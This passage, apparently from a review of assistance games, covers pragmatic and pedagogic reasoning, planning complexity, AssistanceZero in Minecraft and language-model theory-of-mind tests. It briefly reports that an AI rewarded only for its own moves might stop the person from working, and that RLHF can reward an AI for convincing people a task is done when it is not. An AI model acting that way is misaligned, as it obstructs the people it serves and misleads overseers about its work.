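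The lowest level is the solitary human, H0, who always builds at the side for the low shape and does so half the time for the tall one. The literal AI, R1, assumes that it is working with H0. Let b be the probability that it gives to the low shape at the start. After the human builds at the side, Bayes' rule gives

b / [b + ½(1 − b)] = 2b / (1 + b).

When b = 0.2, the formula 2b/(1 + b) gives 1/3. R1 then expects 0.67 points from building at the side and 1.33 from building on top, so it builds on top and completes the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call 2b/(1 + b) a ceiling because it already assumes a perfectly rational H0, so the AI cannot exceed it by assuming that she is more careful.

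This kind of ceiling exists whenever every action a solitary human might take for her goal would be equally sensible for another goal. If k actions are best for her goal, m are best for the other, and the AI initially gives her goal probability b, the ceiling is mb / [mb + k(1 − b)]. In the meal example, a solitary cook could start a sandwich with bread or meat, and a soup with bread, meat or tomatoes. If both meals are equally likely, an AI that sees her start with bread can be only 60% sure that she is making the sandwich.

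The pedagogic human, H2, expects to work with R1 and plans for its response. She also expects R1 to be noisily rational, meaning it sometimes takes the action it considers worse. With a rationality parameter of 1, R1 follows a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time, and a block on top with another on top 12% of the time. These figures give H2 the following expected totals.

| | She wants the low shape | She wants the tall shape |
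|---|---|---|
| **She builds at the side** | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| **She builds on top** | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If she wants the low shape, the side is still her best choice. If she wants the tall shape, she is no longer indifferent between the side and the top. A block at the side gives R1 some reason to suspect the low shape, which makes it more likely to put its own block in the wrong place, so she builds on top.

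The pragmatic AI, R3, assumes it is working with H2. Since a perfectly rational H2 builds at the side only for the low shape, R3 becomes certain of that shape when she builds there. It builds at the side too, and the pair scores 2. If she builds on top, R3 is certain of the tall shape and completes it. She can now get either shape, however unlikely the AI thought it was at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore describe R3 as corrigible, meaning the human can correct it.

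R3 approaches certainty only as H2 approaches full rationality. With the same 20% prior, and R1's parameter still at 1, a block at the side raises the probability R3 assigns to the low shape to 31% if H2 has β = 1, 71% if β = 5, and 95% if β = 10. For R1, the same values of β for H0 give 31%, 33% and 33%. The pragmatic AI would therefore also build the wrong shape if the human were very noisy.

### When one round is enough

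The calculation could continue with an H4 who anticipates R3, an R5 who anticipates H4, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that continuing is unnecessary in games they call action-separable, which meet two conditions.

One condition is that H2's best actions for different goals never overlap, so that each of these actions identifies a single goal. This is not guaranteed. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019), which treats models of teaching, language and value alignment as variants of the same calculation, points out that the model of Fisac and colleagues picks the best action for each goal separately. Two goals can therefore end up with the same action, which leaves the AI unable to tell them apart.

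The other condition, zero-cost teaching, is that for every goal, the identifying action followed by the AI's best response must earn as much as the pair could earn if the AI had known the goal from the start. The block game satisfies this because the pair scores the maximum of 2 for either shape. The paperclip game doesn't, because the human usually earns slightly less than she could on her own move when she makes one of each item.

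According to the theorem, if both conditions hold, the policies of H2 and R3 in the limit of full rationality are an optimal joint policy for the whole game. In the proof, R3 learns the goal from H2's first action, and teaching doesn't reduce the payoff, so the pair earns what a fully informed pair would earn. No pair of policies can earn more for any goal. Since both players receive the same payoff, neither can do better by switching policies, so the two policies are also best responses to each other.

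Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate H2's values by assuming that the AI will know the goal from the next round onwards. This assumption is too optimistic in most games, but it is true in an action-separable game, so reasoning about one round solves the full game.

Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions as it runs. For each action the human might take, it calculates R1's belief, R1's noisy response and the resulting value to H2 under every goal. It then lists H2's best actions for each goal. If an action is already on another goal's list, or if it would reduce the pair's reward, the algorithm reports that the game is not action-separable. Otherwise it returns the lists, and the AI can look up the human's action in them to find her goal.

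The running time is O(|Θ| |A_H| |A_R|), so it grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of AI actions. With 100 of each, that is about a million steps. A coordinator that considered every decision rule for the human would have to evaluate 100^100 rules. The formula excludes the time needed to compute each action's value when the goal is known, which could take far longer than the rest in a task with many rounds.

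### How much the result asks of the human

The theorem depends on a human who notices very small differences in value, because her choice matters only through R1's occasional mistakes. If R1 always took the action it considered best, it would complete the tall shape in the example whatever she did. Either action would score her 0 if she wanted the low shape and 2 if she wanted the tall one, so she would have no reason to prefer one, and R3 could learn nothing.

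As R1's rationality parameter β_R rises, those mistakes become rarer. For a prior b below 1/3, the difference in value between H2's two actions shrinks roughly as 2exp(−κβ_R), where κ = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b). Her own rationality parameter β must therefore grow exponentially in β_R for her action to remain a clear signal. With b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, a β of about 10 makes R3 95% sure of the low shape. With β_R = 10, she would need a β of about 1,700, or more than a billion if the AI had started with a prior of 1%. When b is 1/3 or more, β doesn't need to grow exponentially.

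Very low values of β_R cause a milder problem. If R1 acts almost at random, a person who wants the tall shape gains little by building on top, because R1 hardly responds to what she does. Her β then has to grow faster than 1/β_R.

A designer can avoid both extremes by setting β_R to 1, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do in most of their calculations. This is possible because β_R describes the imaginary R1 in H2's reasoning, not the real AI, which always takes the action it considers best. But setting β_R in the AI's program doesn't make a person imagine an assistant with that error rate.

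The weakness affects how the players settle on the code more than whether they keep to it. Once the AI interprets a block at the side as a request for the low shape, a person who wants the tall shape scores 0 if she builds at the side and 2 if she builds on top. She could learn this from one failure, without recursive reasoning. Until then, she might well put her block at the side without meaning anything by it, and the pragmatic AI would build the wrong shape.

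Action-separable games are also a narrow class. Each goal needs its own action, so there cannot be more goals than human actions. The Minecraft game has far more possible houses than actions, so no single move could identify the plan, and the human can only narrow down the possibilities one move at a time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open the case in which an action is best for several goals and so rules out only some of the others. Most practical tasks are probably of this kind.

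They also tested the method only by calculation, on the block example, so nobody has yet shown that people supply the signals it relies on. The most important choice is made by a person who wants the tall shape. The side and the top look equally good to her, and she has to choose the top because of what choosing the side would suggest. The students who placed points in the corners of a rectangle made similar choices, but they knew that their task was to teach.

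## Computing and learning good joint policies

The one-round algorithm of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac is fast, but it works only when a single human action can reveal the goal without losing reward. In other games, finding a good joint policy can take an enormous amount of computation. The amount depends largely on which players have private information.

### How hard the problem can get

Suppose two players each choose between two actions in each of five rounds, and after every round each privately receives one of two signals. A policy specifies an action for every sequence of signals the player might have received so far, and there are 31 such sequences across the five rounds (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). So each player has 2^31 possible policies, and there are about 4.6 × 10^18 pairs of policies. A sixth round would raise the number of pairs to about 8.5 × 10^37.

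This is a small decentralised POMDP. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies in such problems is NEXP-complete, even with only two players. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so no algorithm can solve every case of it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

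An ordinary POMDP is easier because it has one decision-maker. The best action after one history of observations doesn't depend on what the decision-maker would have done after another, so a planner can work through the histories one at a time and reuse the same memory. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that POMDPs with a limited number of rounds are PSPACE-complete. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory, but the hardest probably take exponential time, though nobody has proved this. With two privately informed players, a planner can't treat the histories separately, because each player has to act without knowing which history the other has seen.

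In an assistance game, only the human has private information, so the coordinator from the reduction to a POMDP can plan for both players. This puts the planning problem in PSPACE. A planner can save memory by trying the coordinator's exponentially many lists of human actions one at a time, but trying them all still takes exponential time.

These results are about exact solutions in the worst case. They don't rule out fast methods for games with a helpful structure, or approximate methods that usually do well.

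### Using the human's knowledge to shorten the search

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid trying the lists. In their cooking game with two ingredients, each player can prepare either ingredient or do nothing. With six recipes, the coordinator has 729 lists for the human (3^6, since each list gives one action per recipe) and three actions for the AI. It must therefore consider 2,187 combinations each round, whereas their method considers only the AI's three actions.

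The planner works backwards from the last round and builds conditional plans for the AI. A conditional plan σ consists of an action a to take now and a follow-up plan σ_h for each action h that the human might take. For each plan, the planner stores the total reward from every combination of world state s and goal θ. The human knows both the state and the goal, so once the AI's plan is fixed, the planner can look up which of her actions is best:

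V(σ; s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max_h Σ T(s′ | s, h, a) V(σ_h; s′, θ).

The sum runs over the next states s′. An ordinary POMDP update would average over observations with known probabilities instead of maximizing over h. Malik and colleagues prove that their version still finds an optimal joint policy. To model a noisily rational human, they replace the maximum with an average weighted by her probability of choosing each action.

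Unlike the model of Fisac and colleagues, the method also does not require a search for a fixed point between the human's choices and the AI's interpretation of them. Each plan specifies how the AI will respond to each action, so the planner can calculate the human's choice directly. The planner then selects the plan with the highest average reward under the AI's initial belief.

The table compares the time that exact planning took with two ingredients.

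| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Additional ingredients were harder to handle, because every plan needs a follow-up for each human action. With three actions per player, there are 81 two-round plans (3 × 3^3) and about 1.6 million three-round plans before the planner discards the inferior ones. With four actions per player, there are 1,024 two-round plans and about 4.4 trillion three-round plans. In the experiment with three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours.

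For larger games, Malik and colleagues added the same idea to a method that estimates values from random simulations. With four recipes and four ingredients, the modified method earned an average reward of 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for the original, although the margins of error were wide.

They also checked how much the result depended on the human's behaviour. When a simulated human taught the AI, the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if she was only noisily rational. When she acted as if she were alone, the rate fell to about 70% if she was perfectly rational and about 40% if she was not. A pilot study gave some evidence that real people do teach, but the researchers describe it as very preliminary.

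### Training an AI to help in Minecraft

This method stores values for every goal, so it cannot handle the Minecraft game, which has over 10^400 possible houses. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and trained a neural network to approximate the best response to that model. They did not try to solve the game exactly or find the optimal joint policy.

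They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that led to more reward. The trained AI didn't help. Part of the reward came from the human's moves, which the AI hardly controlled, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes lost a point. The clearest pattern in the rewards was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the AI learned to do almost nothing. After several adjustments, it built 7% of the house.

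One of these adjustments rewarded the AI only for its own moves. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this could be dangerous, because the AI might gain by stopping the person from working so that it could do the work itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house separately from learning what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules. In Minecraft, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a house plan that the AI cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network with four outputs:

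- the probability of choosing each AI action
- the total reward to expect from here on
- the probability of each block type at every location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next.

The third output is the AI's belief about the goal. The grid has 1,100 locations and ten block types, which allows far too many houses to give each its own probability, so the network outputs ten probabilities for each location, one per block type. These probabilities leave out connections between blocks, such as the fact that a whole layer is usually either right or wrong. They are still enough to calculate an expected reward because the rewards for separate blocks add up. When the person breaks a block, the network produces new probabilities for the entire house, which can lower the AI's confidence in every other block of that layer.

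To choose a move, AssistanceZero simulates many possible continuations. In each simulation, it picks the AI action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c π(a) √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations of action a, π(a) is the network's initial probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c controls how much the search explores. The program then draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out the next state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. When a simulation reaches a new state, the network estimates the reward still to come, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. After many simulations, the program favours the actions it has tried most often.

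The network trains on simulated games. It learns to predict the true house, the human's actual moves and the reward that followed, and to match the search's choice of actions. With a human model based on imitation, the resulting AI built 27% of the house and reduced the human's place and break actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose moves alone.

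### Human models and baselines

The human model used in training affected how well the AI worked with other partners. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models, trained an AI with each, and tested every AI with all eight. Two models maximised reward, three imitated the recorded players, and three combined imitation with planning. The recorded players had built some of their houses with an expert helper. AIs trained with the reward-maximising models generally did worst with other partners. Those trained with the combined models did best, so the researchers used one of those models for the remaining tests.

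The paper then compares AssistanceZero with versions of two common methods for training AI assistants. The pretrained AI learned to predict a builder's moves without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The fine-tuned AI started from the pretrained one and learned to imitate the expert helper. The table shows the results with the combined human model.

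| AI | Human actions | Share of house built by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned AI learned from only nine recorded games with the expert, so more recordings might have narrowed the gap. The researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains chatbots on people's judgements of their responses. They argue that single moves in Minecraft are hard to judge because usually more than half of them only change the AI's position.

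In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned AI, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned AI an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The study is small, but it supports the claim that an AI can train with a simulated person and then help real ones. It doesn't show how close any pair came to the optimal joint policy, since the AI learned a response to one fixed model of a person and the participants weren't trained to signal their plans.

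### Learning together over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do prove a guarantee about joint policies, but for a simpler game that the players repeat for T rounds. In each round, the human has a preference and takes an action. The AI sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike in the original assistance game, the AI sees this reward.

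Assistance regret measures the players' performance. It is α times the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences, minus what the players actually earned, where α is a chosen factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the best pair would have earned 900 points over 1,000 rounds and the players earn 500. Their regret is 400 with α = 1, and about 69 with α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63).

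One efficient way to find good policies is to turn the problem into one of choosing a menu. Suppose six wishes are equally likely, the human has two buttons, and the AI responds to each button by fetching one of three boxes. Box A satisfies wishes 1 to 4, box B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and box C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. Once the AI's response to each button is fixed, the human's best policy is to press whichever button brings a suitable box. The planner therefore only has to choose the AI's policy, which amounts to a menu of two boxes.

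Box B satisfies three wishes on its own, but it adds only one to a menu that already includes A. A function with such diminishing returns is called submodular, and fast methods can find a good menu for it. A greedy planner would choose A first and then B or C, satisfying five wishes. The best menu, B and C, satisfies all six. With k buttons, each greedy choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best menu. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap remains, which is less than 1/e. The greedy menu is therefore at least 1 − 1/e times as good as the best one.

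In the general game, the human's action can also earn reward directly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach the same factor for this game by optimising over fractional mixtures of responses, then rounding the result to a definite policy.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless RP = NP. Choosing boxes to satisfy as many wishes as possible is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best result is NP-hard. If someone had an efficient learning algorithm for the repeated game that beat this factor, they could run it on wishes drawn at random from a coverage problem and check whether any of its policies satisfied enough of them. This test might miss a good menu, but it would never falsely report one. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with this one-sided error, and few computer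 scientists believe that it contains all of NP.

The players also have to coordinate while learning separately. In the proposed method, the human runs an algorithm that uses her past preferences to compute policies for both players, and she follows her own. The AI learns from the rewards which response works best for each of her actions. Whenever she changes her policy, the AI may have to relearn its responses, so her algorithm changes policy only on the order of √T times. With p policy changes, the AI loses on the order of √(Tp), or T^(3/4) when p = √T.

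The players can reduce the regret to the order of T^(1/2) if they agree on a code before play. The human then announces each change with a sequence of actions that encodes the policy the AI should adopt. This rate is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. Whether players can reach it without a code is an open question.

Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and T^(1/2) is 100, or 0.01 per round. The full bounds are much larger because they also depend on the number of actions. With ten actions for each player, the first bound is about 100 × T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. Since no pair can lose more than one point per round, that bound guarantees nothing until T exceeds 100 million. Actual losses may be far smaller.

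### What the guarantee requires

The AI's part is relatively easy to implement, since any learning algorithm that adapts well enough to changes will do. The human's part is much harder. She has to keep track of all her past preferences, solve an optimisation problem with them, and take the action it assigns to her current preference. She must take that action even when the AI hasn't yet learned what it means and another would earn more immediately. No ordinary user would behave like this. A more modest lesson for design is probably that people should be able to keep their habits for long periods, and the AI should adapt quickly when those habits change.

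The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that it fails if an adversary chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. Suppose there are three wishes but only two buttons, and the players score a point when the AI fulfils the current wish. The players choose their policies separately, so even if both randomise, there is always some wish that they will fulfil at most half the time, and the adversary picks that one. In hindsight, a fixed pair of policies could have covered the two most frequent wishes and scored in at least two-thirds of the rounds. The regret for α = 1 is therefore at least T/6, so the average regret per round stays at or above 1/6 however long they play.

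With five wishes and four buttons, the best pair scores in at least 80% of rounds. The players still score in at most half of rounds, which is less than 1 − 1/e times 80%, so the weaker guarantee fails too. What a real person wants may also depend on what the AI has just done, so the theorem doesn't cover her either, even though she isn't an adversary.

### Whether the theory applies to trained networks

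Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has published on assistance games, doubts that they solve the main problem with AI built by deep learning. Training searches through a vast set of possible programs for one that scores well. To behave like the AI in an assistance game, the resulting program would have to track its uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by watching them. But training constrains only what the program does on the training examples. Many programs would behave the same way on those examples, and only some of them would track and reduce uncertainty in this way.

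Shah separates the question of what an AI should do, which assistance games address, from the question of how to make it do that. He considers the second question more urgent, but doesn't conclude that the theory is irrelevant. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, goes further and considers assistance games mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning.

AssistanceZero is good evidence against Turner's view, since it used deep learning to find a helpful policy in a very large assistance game. It also produces an explicit estimate of the goal that people can inspect. But it doesn't answer Shah's objection, because with the search switched off, the AI chooses moves from the network's action probabilities alone, and these don't have to depend on its estimate of the house. The network may have learned to infer the goal and act on it, or just many habits that work on similar houses. The test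 houses were new to the AI but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results can't show which it learned. The difference would matter most in situations unlike those in training.

### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model with an assistance game. The players would act by sending messages, and the goal would be a written task description hidden from the AI. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the AI had completed the task. RLHF can reward an AI for convincing people that it has succeeded, but in this game, fooling the simulated user would earn no reward if the judge noticed that the task was unfinished. The AI would also have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation.

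Recent training methods use parts of this design. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a language model learns through repeated conversations with a fixed user simulator, much as AssistanceZero learned with a fixed human model. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a teacher model sees the simulated user's mental state and uses it to produce training examples for the AI. Neither method requires the trained model to represent its uncertainty explicitly, so Shah's objection applies to both.

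Another approach keeps the belief about the goal outside the network. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replace the single fixed goal with a changing set of goals in ordinary language. For example, a shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later add that the cake is for 12 people and must contain no dairy. A language model proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation, compares them in pairs and drops the unlikely ones. In shopping, household and coding tasks, the method did better than systems that didn't track goals, but the researchers don't claim it is optimal.

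Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use such beliefs to decide when the AI should ask a question. Suppose the AI is 60% sure what a user wants. The right result scores 10 points, the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question that would settle the matter subtracts 1. If the AI gets only one attempt, acting has an expected score of 6 and asking has a score of 9, so it should ask. If the user can correct a wrong result, and the correction subtracts 1 point, acting first has an expected score of 9.6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9), so the AI should act first.

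On a test of household planning, their method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they were made to reason for longer. The program explicitly compares asking with acting, which partly avoids Shah's objection, but it still relies on a language model to suggest what the user might want and to judge how likely each suggestion is. The users in these tests were also language models. To make the test more realistic, the researchers gave the AI a model of the user that differed from the simulated user it faced, but real people may differ from both.

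*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an AI that helps a programmer without inferring her goal. The AI writes the code that is easy to predict and leaves the design decisions to her. This avoids acting on a wrong guess about her goal, but the AI can't help with steps that depend on knowing it. The pretrained AI in Minecraft followed a similar rule, acting only when it was confident of the person's next move, and it built 2.3% of the house.

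## When the AI misjudges how deeply the human reasons

An AI that infers a person's goal from her actions can misjudge whether an action is ordinary or meant to teach it.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares these two mistakes. In its opening example, an AI tries to learn whether people may walk on the grass by watching a person walk somewhere. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a solitary human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that she can. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

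The AI starts 50% sure that the grass is open, and it will later make a delivery along the same route. Crossing the grass earns 6 points if it is open and loses 12 if it is off limits, while taking the pavement earns nothing. The AI can also ask the person first, which loses 1 point.

If she walks on the grass, a literal AI and a pragmatic AI both cross it too. If she keeps to the pavement, they draw different conclusions. The literal AI still sees a one-third chance that the grass is open, so it asks, which is worth 1 point on average (6/3 − 1). The pragmatic AI reasons that a teacher would have used the grass if she could, so it is certain that the grass is off limits and takes the pavement without asking. The table shows the average score for each pairing.

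| | Literal AI | Pragmatic AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Solitary human** | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| **Pedagogic human** | 2.5 | 3 |

The pragmatic AI does best with a pedagogic human and worst with a solitary one. Even when the grass is open, the solitary human takes the pavement half the time, for no particular reason. The pragmatic AI takes this to mean the grass is off limits and gives up 6 points.

### Why one mistake is worse than the other

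Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in the same order in every common-payoff game, although some may tie:

pedagogic human, pragmatic AI ≥ pedagogic human, literal AI ≥ solitary human, literal AI ≥ solitary human, pragmatic AI.

The proof starts with the best pairing and changes one player at a time. The pragmatic AI is the best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal AI cannot raise the payoff. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal AI as the solitary human does, so replacing her with a solitary human cannot raise it either. Finally, the literal AI is the best response to the solitary human, so switching back to the pragmatic AI cannot help. For the proof to work, the human's teaching only has to be no worse than acting alone.

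It follows that treating a teacher as a solitary human is never worse than treating a solitary human as a teacher. But a designer chooses only the AI, and the ranking shows only that the literal AI has the better worst case (2.25 against 1.5 in the garden), not which AI does better on average. In the garden, the pragmatic AI does better on average if more than 60% of people teach. If each question lost 1.5 points instead of 1, that threshold would fall to a third. The literal AI is therefore the safer choice for a designer who knows nothing about the users, but the pragmatic AI could be the better choice if there is good evidence that most of them teach.

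### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group earned points only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that a learner would see their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. People in the second group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

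Milli and Dragan then had a literal AI and a pragmatic AI infer the rules from these routes. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic AI was significantly less accurate with people who acted for themselves than the literal AI was with people who taught. But the literal AI also did slightly better than the pragmatic AI with the people who taught, although this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic AI had done better with simulated teachers, who followed its model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from that model.

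One reason is that some of the people told to teach were hardly teaching. The solitary model better described 89.7% of the people who acted for themselves, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic AI's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal AI's hardly changed. The pragmatic AI was still more accurate than the literal AI in that simulation, so people must also have differed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

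This is a single experiment with one model of teaching, and its participants thought they were teaching another person. The result is still a warning, because the model came from leading research on how people teach, and Ho and colleagues had tuned it to these same demonstrations. A designer with a new task and new users would usually have a worse model.

### Does responding more strongly to the human make up for it?

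Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic AI has an advantage even when it is wrong about how the human reasons, because it responds more strongly to her actions and so gives her more control over the result. Their block game supports this. The pragmatic AI completes whichever shape her block indicates, while a literal AI that initially gives the low shape a 20% chance builds the tall one whichever block she places.

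But this control helps only a person who uses it. A solitary human who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side half the time, and when she does this with the pragmatic AI, she gets the low shape. Averaged over both goals, she scores 1.2 with the pragmatic AI and 1.6 with the literal AI, as the ranking requires. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe what she could achieve, whereas the ranking is based on what she will achieve if she keeps acting as though she were alone.

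Their argument works better against another assumption in the proof, that the AI's prior is correct. The literal AI is the best response to a solitary human only if people want the low shape about as rarely as its prior implies. If they want it half the time but the AI's prior is still 20%, a solitary human scores 1.5 with the pragmatic AI and only 1 with the literal one. The pragmatic AI does better because it responds more strongly to her actions, so its bad prior hurts her less.

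A strong response doesn't always make an AI easier to correct, though. In the garden, the literal AI already crosses the grass whenever she does, and its question gives her another chance to correct it, while the pragmatic AI is too confident to ask.

### How deeply people reason

The largest study of the question suggests that people don't have a fixed depth of reasoning that the AI could measure, which makes it harder to choose between the two AIs. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games. In each game, two players chose between two actions, and their payoffs could differ. Each participant played 20 games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback between games.

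Zhu and colleagues scored each theory by how far it improved on random guessing, where 100% meant matching a neural network trained on the same decisions. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model of level-1 players who make noisy choices and dislike risk scored 82%. Fixing everyone at level 2 but letting the amount of noise vary from game to game raised the score to 96%. Letting the levels vary as well added only one percentage point.

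People's depth of reasoning may change with the game, but changes in how reliably they act on their reasoning explain much more. Choices were noisier in games that took more steps to solve or involved awkward trade-offs. People also took longer over these games and, in a follow-up with 500 new games, felt less sure of their answers, although these correlations were modest (0.21 to 0.24).

This is a problem for any AI that assigns each person one level and one rationality parameter and uses them for every task. Someone who seems to reason less deeply in a hard task may be reasoning just as deeply and making more mistakes. In the block game, for example, a pragmatic AI that had measured a β of 5 in an easy task would read far too much into a block at the side if the person's β in this game were only 1.

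Zhu and colleagues studied differences between games, not between people, and their players were strangers who met once. Someone who works with the same AI every day may behave more predictably. There is also evidence that people reason about why an AI communicates as it does. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested an assistance system that issued alerts during a time-critical simulation. People worked out what the system left unsaid and preferred not to have it spelled out. In that study, though, the human was interpreting the AI. Someone who understands a brief alert may still walk on the pavement without considering what an AI will infer from it.

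### Knowing the level is not enough

Even an AI that correctly judges how deeply a person reasons can predict that person's choices badly. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) had people play a medic or a firefighter who chose between two rooms of a burning building at the same moment as an AI partner. Sometimes the pair saved more people by going to the same room and sometimes by splitting up. One AI learned only from its own choices and results. The other also predicted the human's choice, assuming the human learned in that same simple way, and then chose the best response.

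In simulations, pairs did best when only one partner predicted the other. The researchers then tested 194 people and hid the AI's choices from them, so they would have little basis for reasoning about it. Teams with the AI that made predictions scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and teams with the simpler AI scored 0.65, although the predicting AI should have had the advantage. Its model of the human matched at most 65% of people's choices. Fitting five parameters to each person raised the match to 80%. In later simulations that replayed people's recorded choices, the fitted model improved results where the partners needed to split up.

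An earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020), did find a benefit with people. An AI prepared soup with a human partner in a video game and inferred which job the partner was heading for. It earned about 122 points more per map than an AI that ignored the partner's intentions, in a game where a dish served at once was worth 150. Its reasoning amounted to leaving a job to the partner if the partner was closer to it. The results probably differ largely because this AI could watch its partner walk towards the onions, whereas the one in the burning building had to predict a choice before seeing any of it. A rough model of a person can be enough if the AI can watch her act and correct itself.

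### How well language models track nested beliefs

A language model that acts as a pragmatic AI needs at least second-order beliefs, because it has to consider what the person thinks it knows. A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models of the GPT-4 generation matched adults on standard tests and outperformed people on questions with six layers of belief, but still failed on simple adversarial examples.

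*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many older tests were easier than they looked. One example asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and each knew that the others were watching, the answer is where it went. In one widely used benchmark, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions had a separate event behind each layer.

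You and your colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that do have one. The table shows how often models were right when they answered directly, without being prompted to reason step by step.

| | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Average of four leading models | 73.5% | 44.6% | 20.0% |

The two-layer results matter most for work with people, because few people are likely to plan around a fourth layer. Participants in a small pilot answered only 6.7% of the four-layer questions correctly, although they couldn't reread the stories as the models could. A model that gets half of the two-layer questions wrong will often misjudge what a person expects it to know.

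Much of the weakness seems to be in keeping track of nested beliefs. You et al. had each model list the events once, with who saw each event and who knew they had seen it, then used an ordinary program to work out the nested beliefs. With this method, GPT-6 Sol answered 76% of the four-layer questions about the written stories correctly, compared with 42% when it reasoned step by step.

Answering questions about a story is also different from coordinating with someone. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. A chef and a carpenter might see "oven", "saw", "table" and "water". If each knows the other's profession, "table" is a sensible choice because it relates to both. If only the chef knows, the chef should pick "saw", since the carpenter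 has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, both should pick "water".

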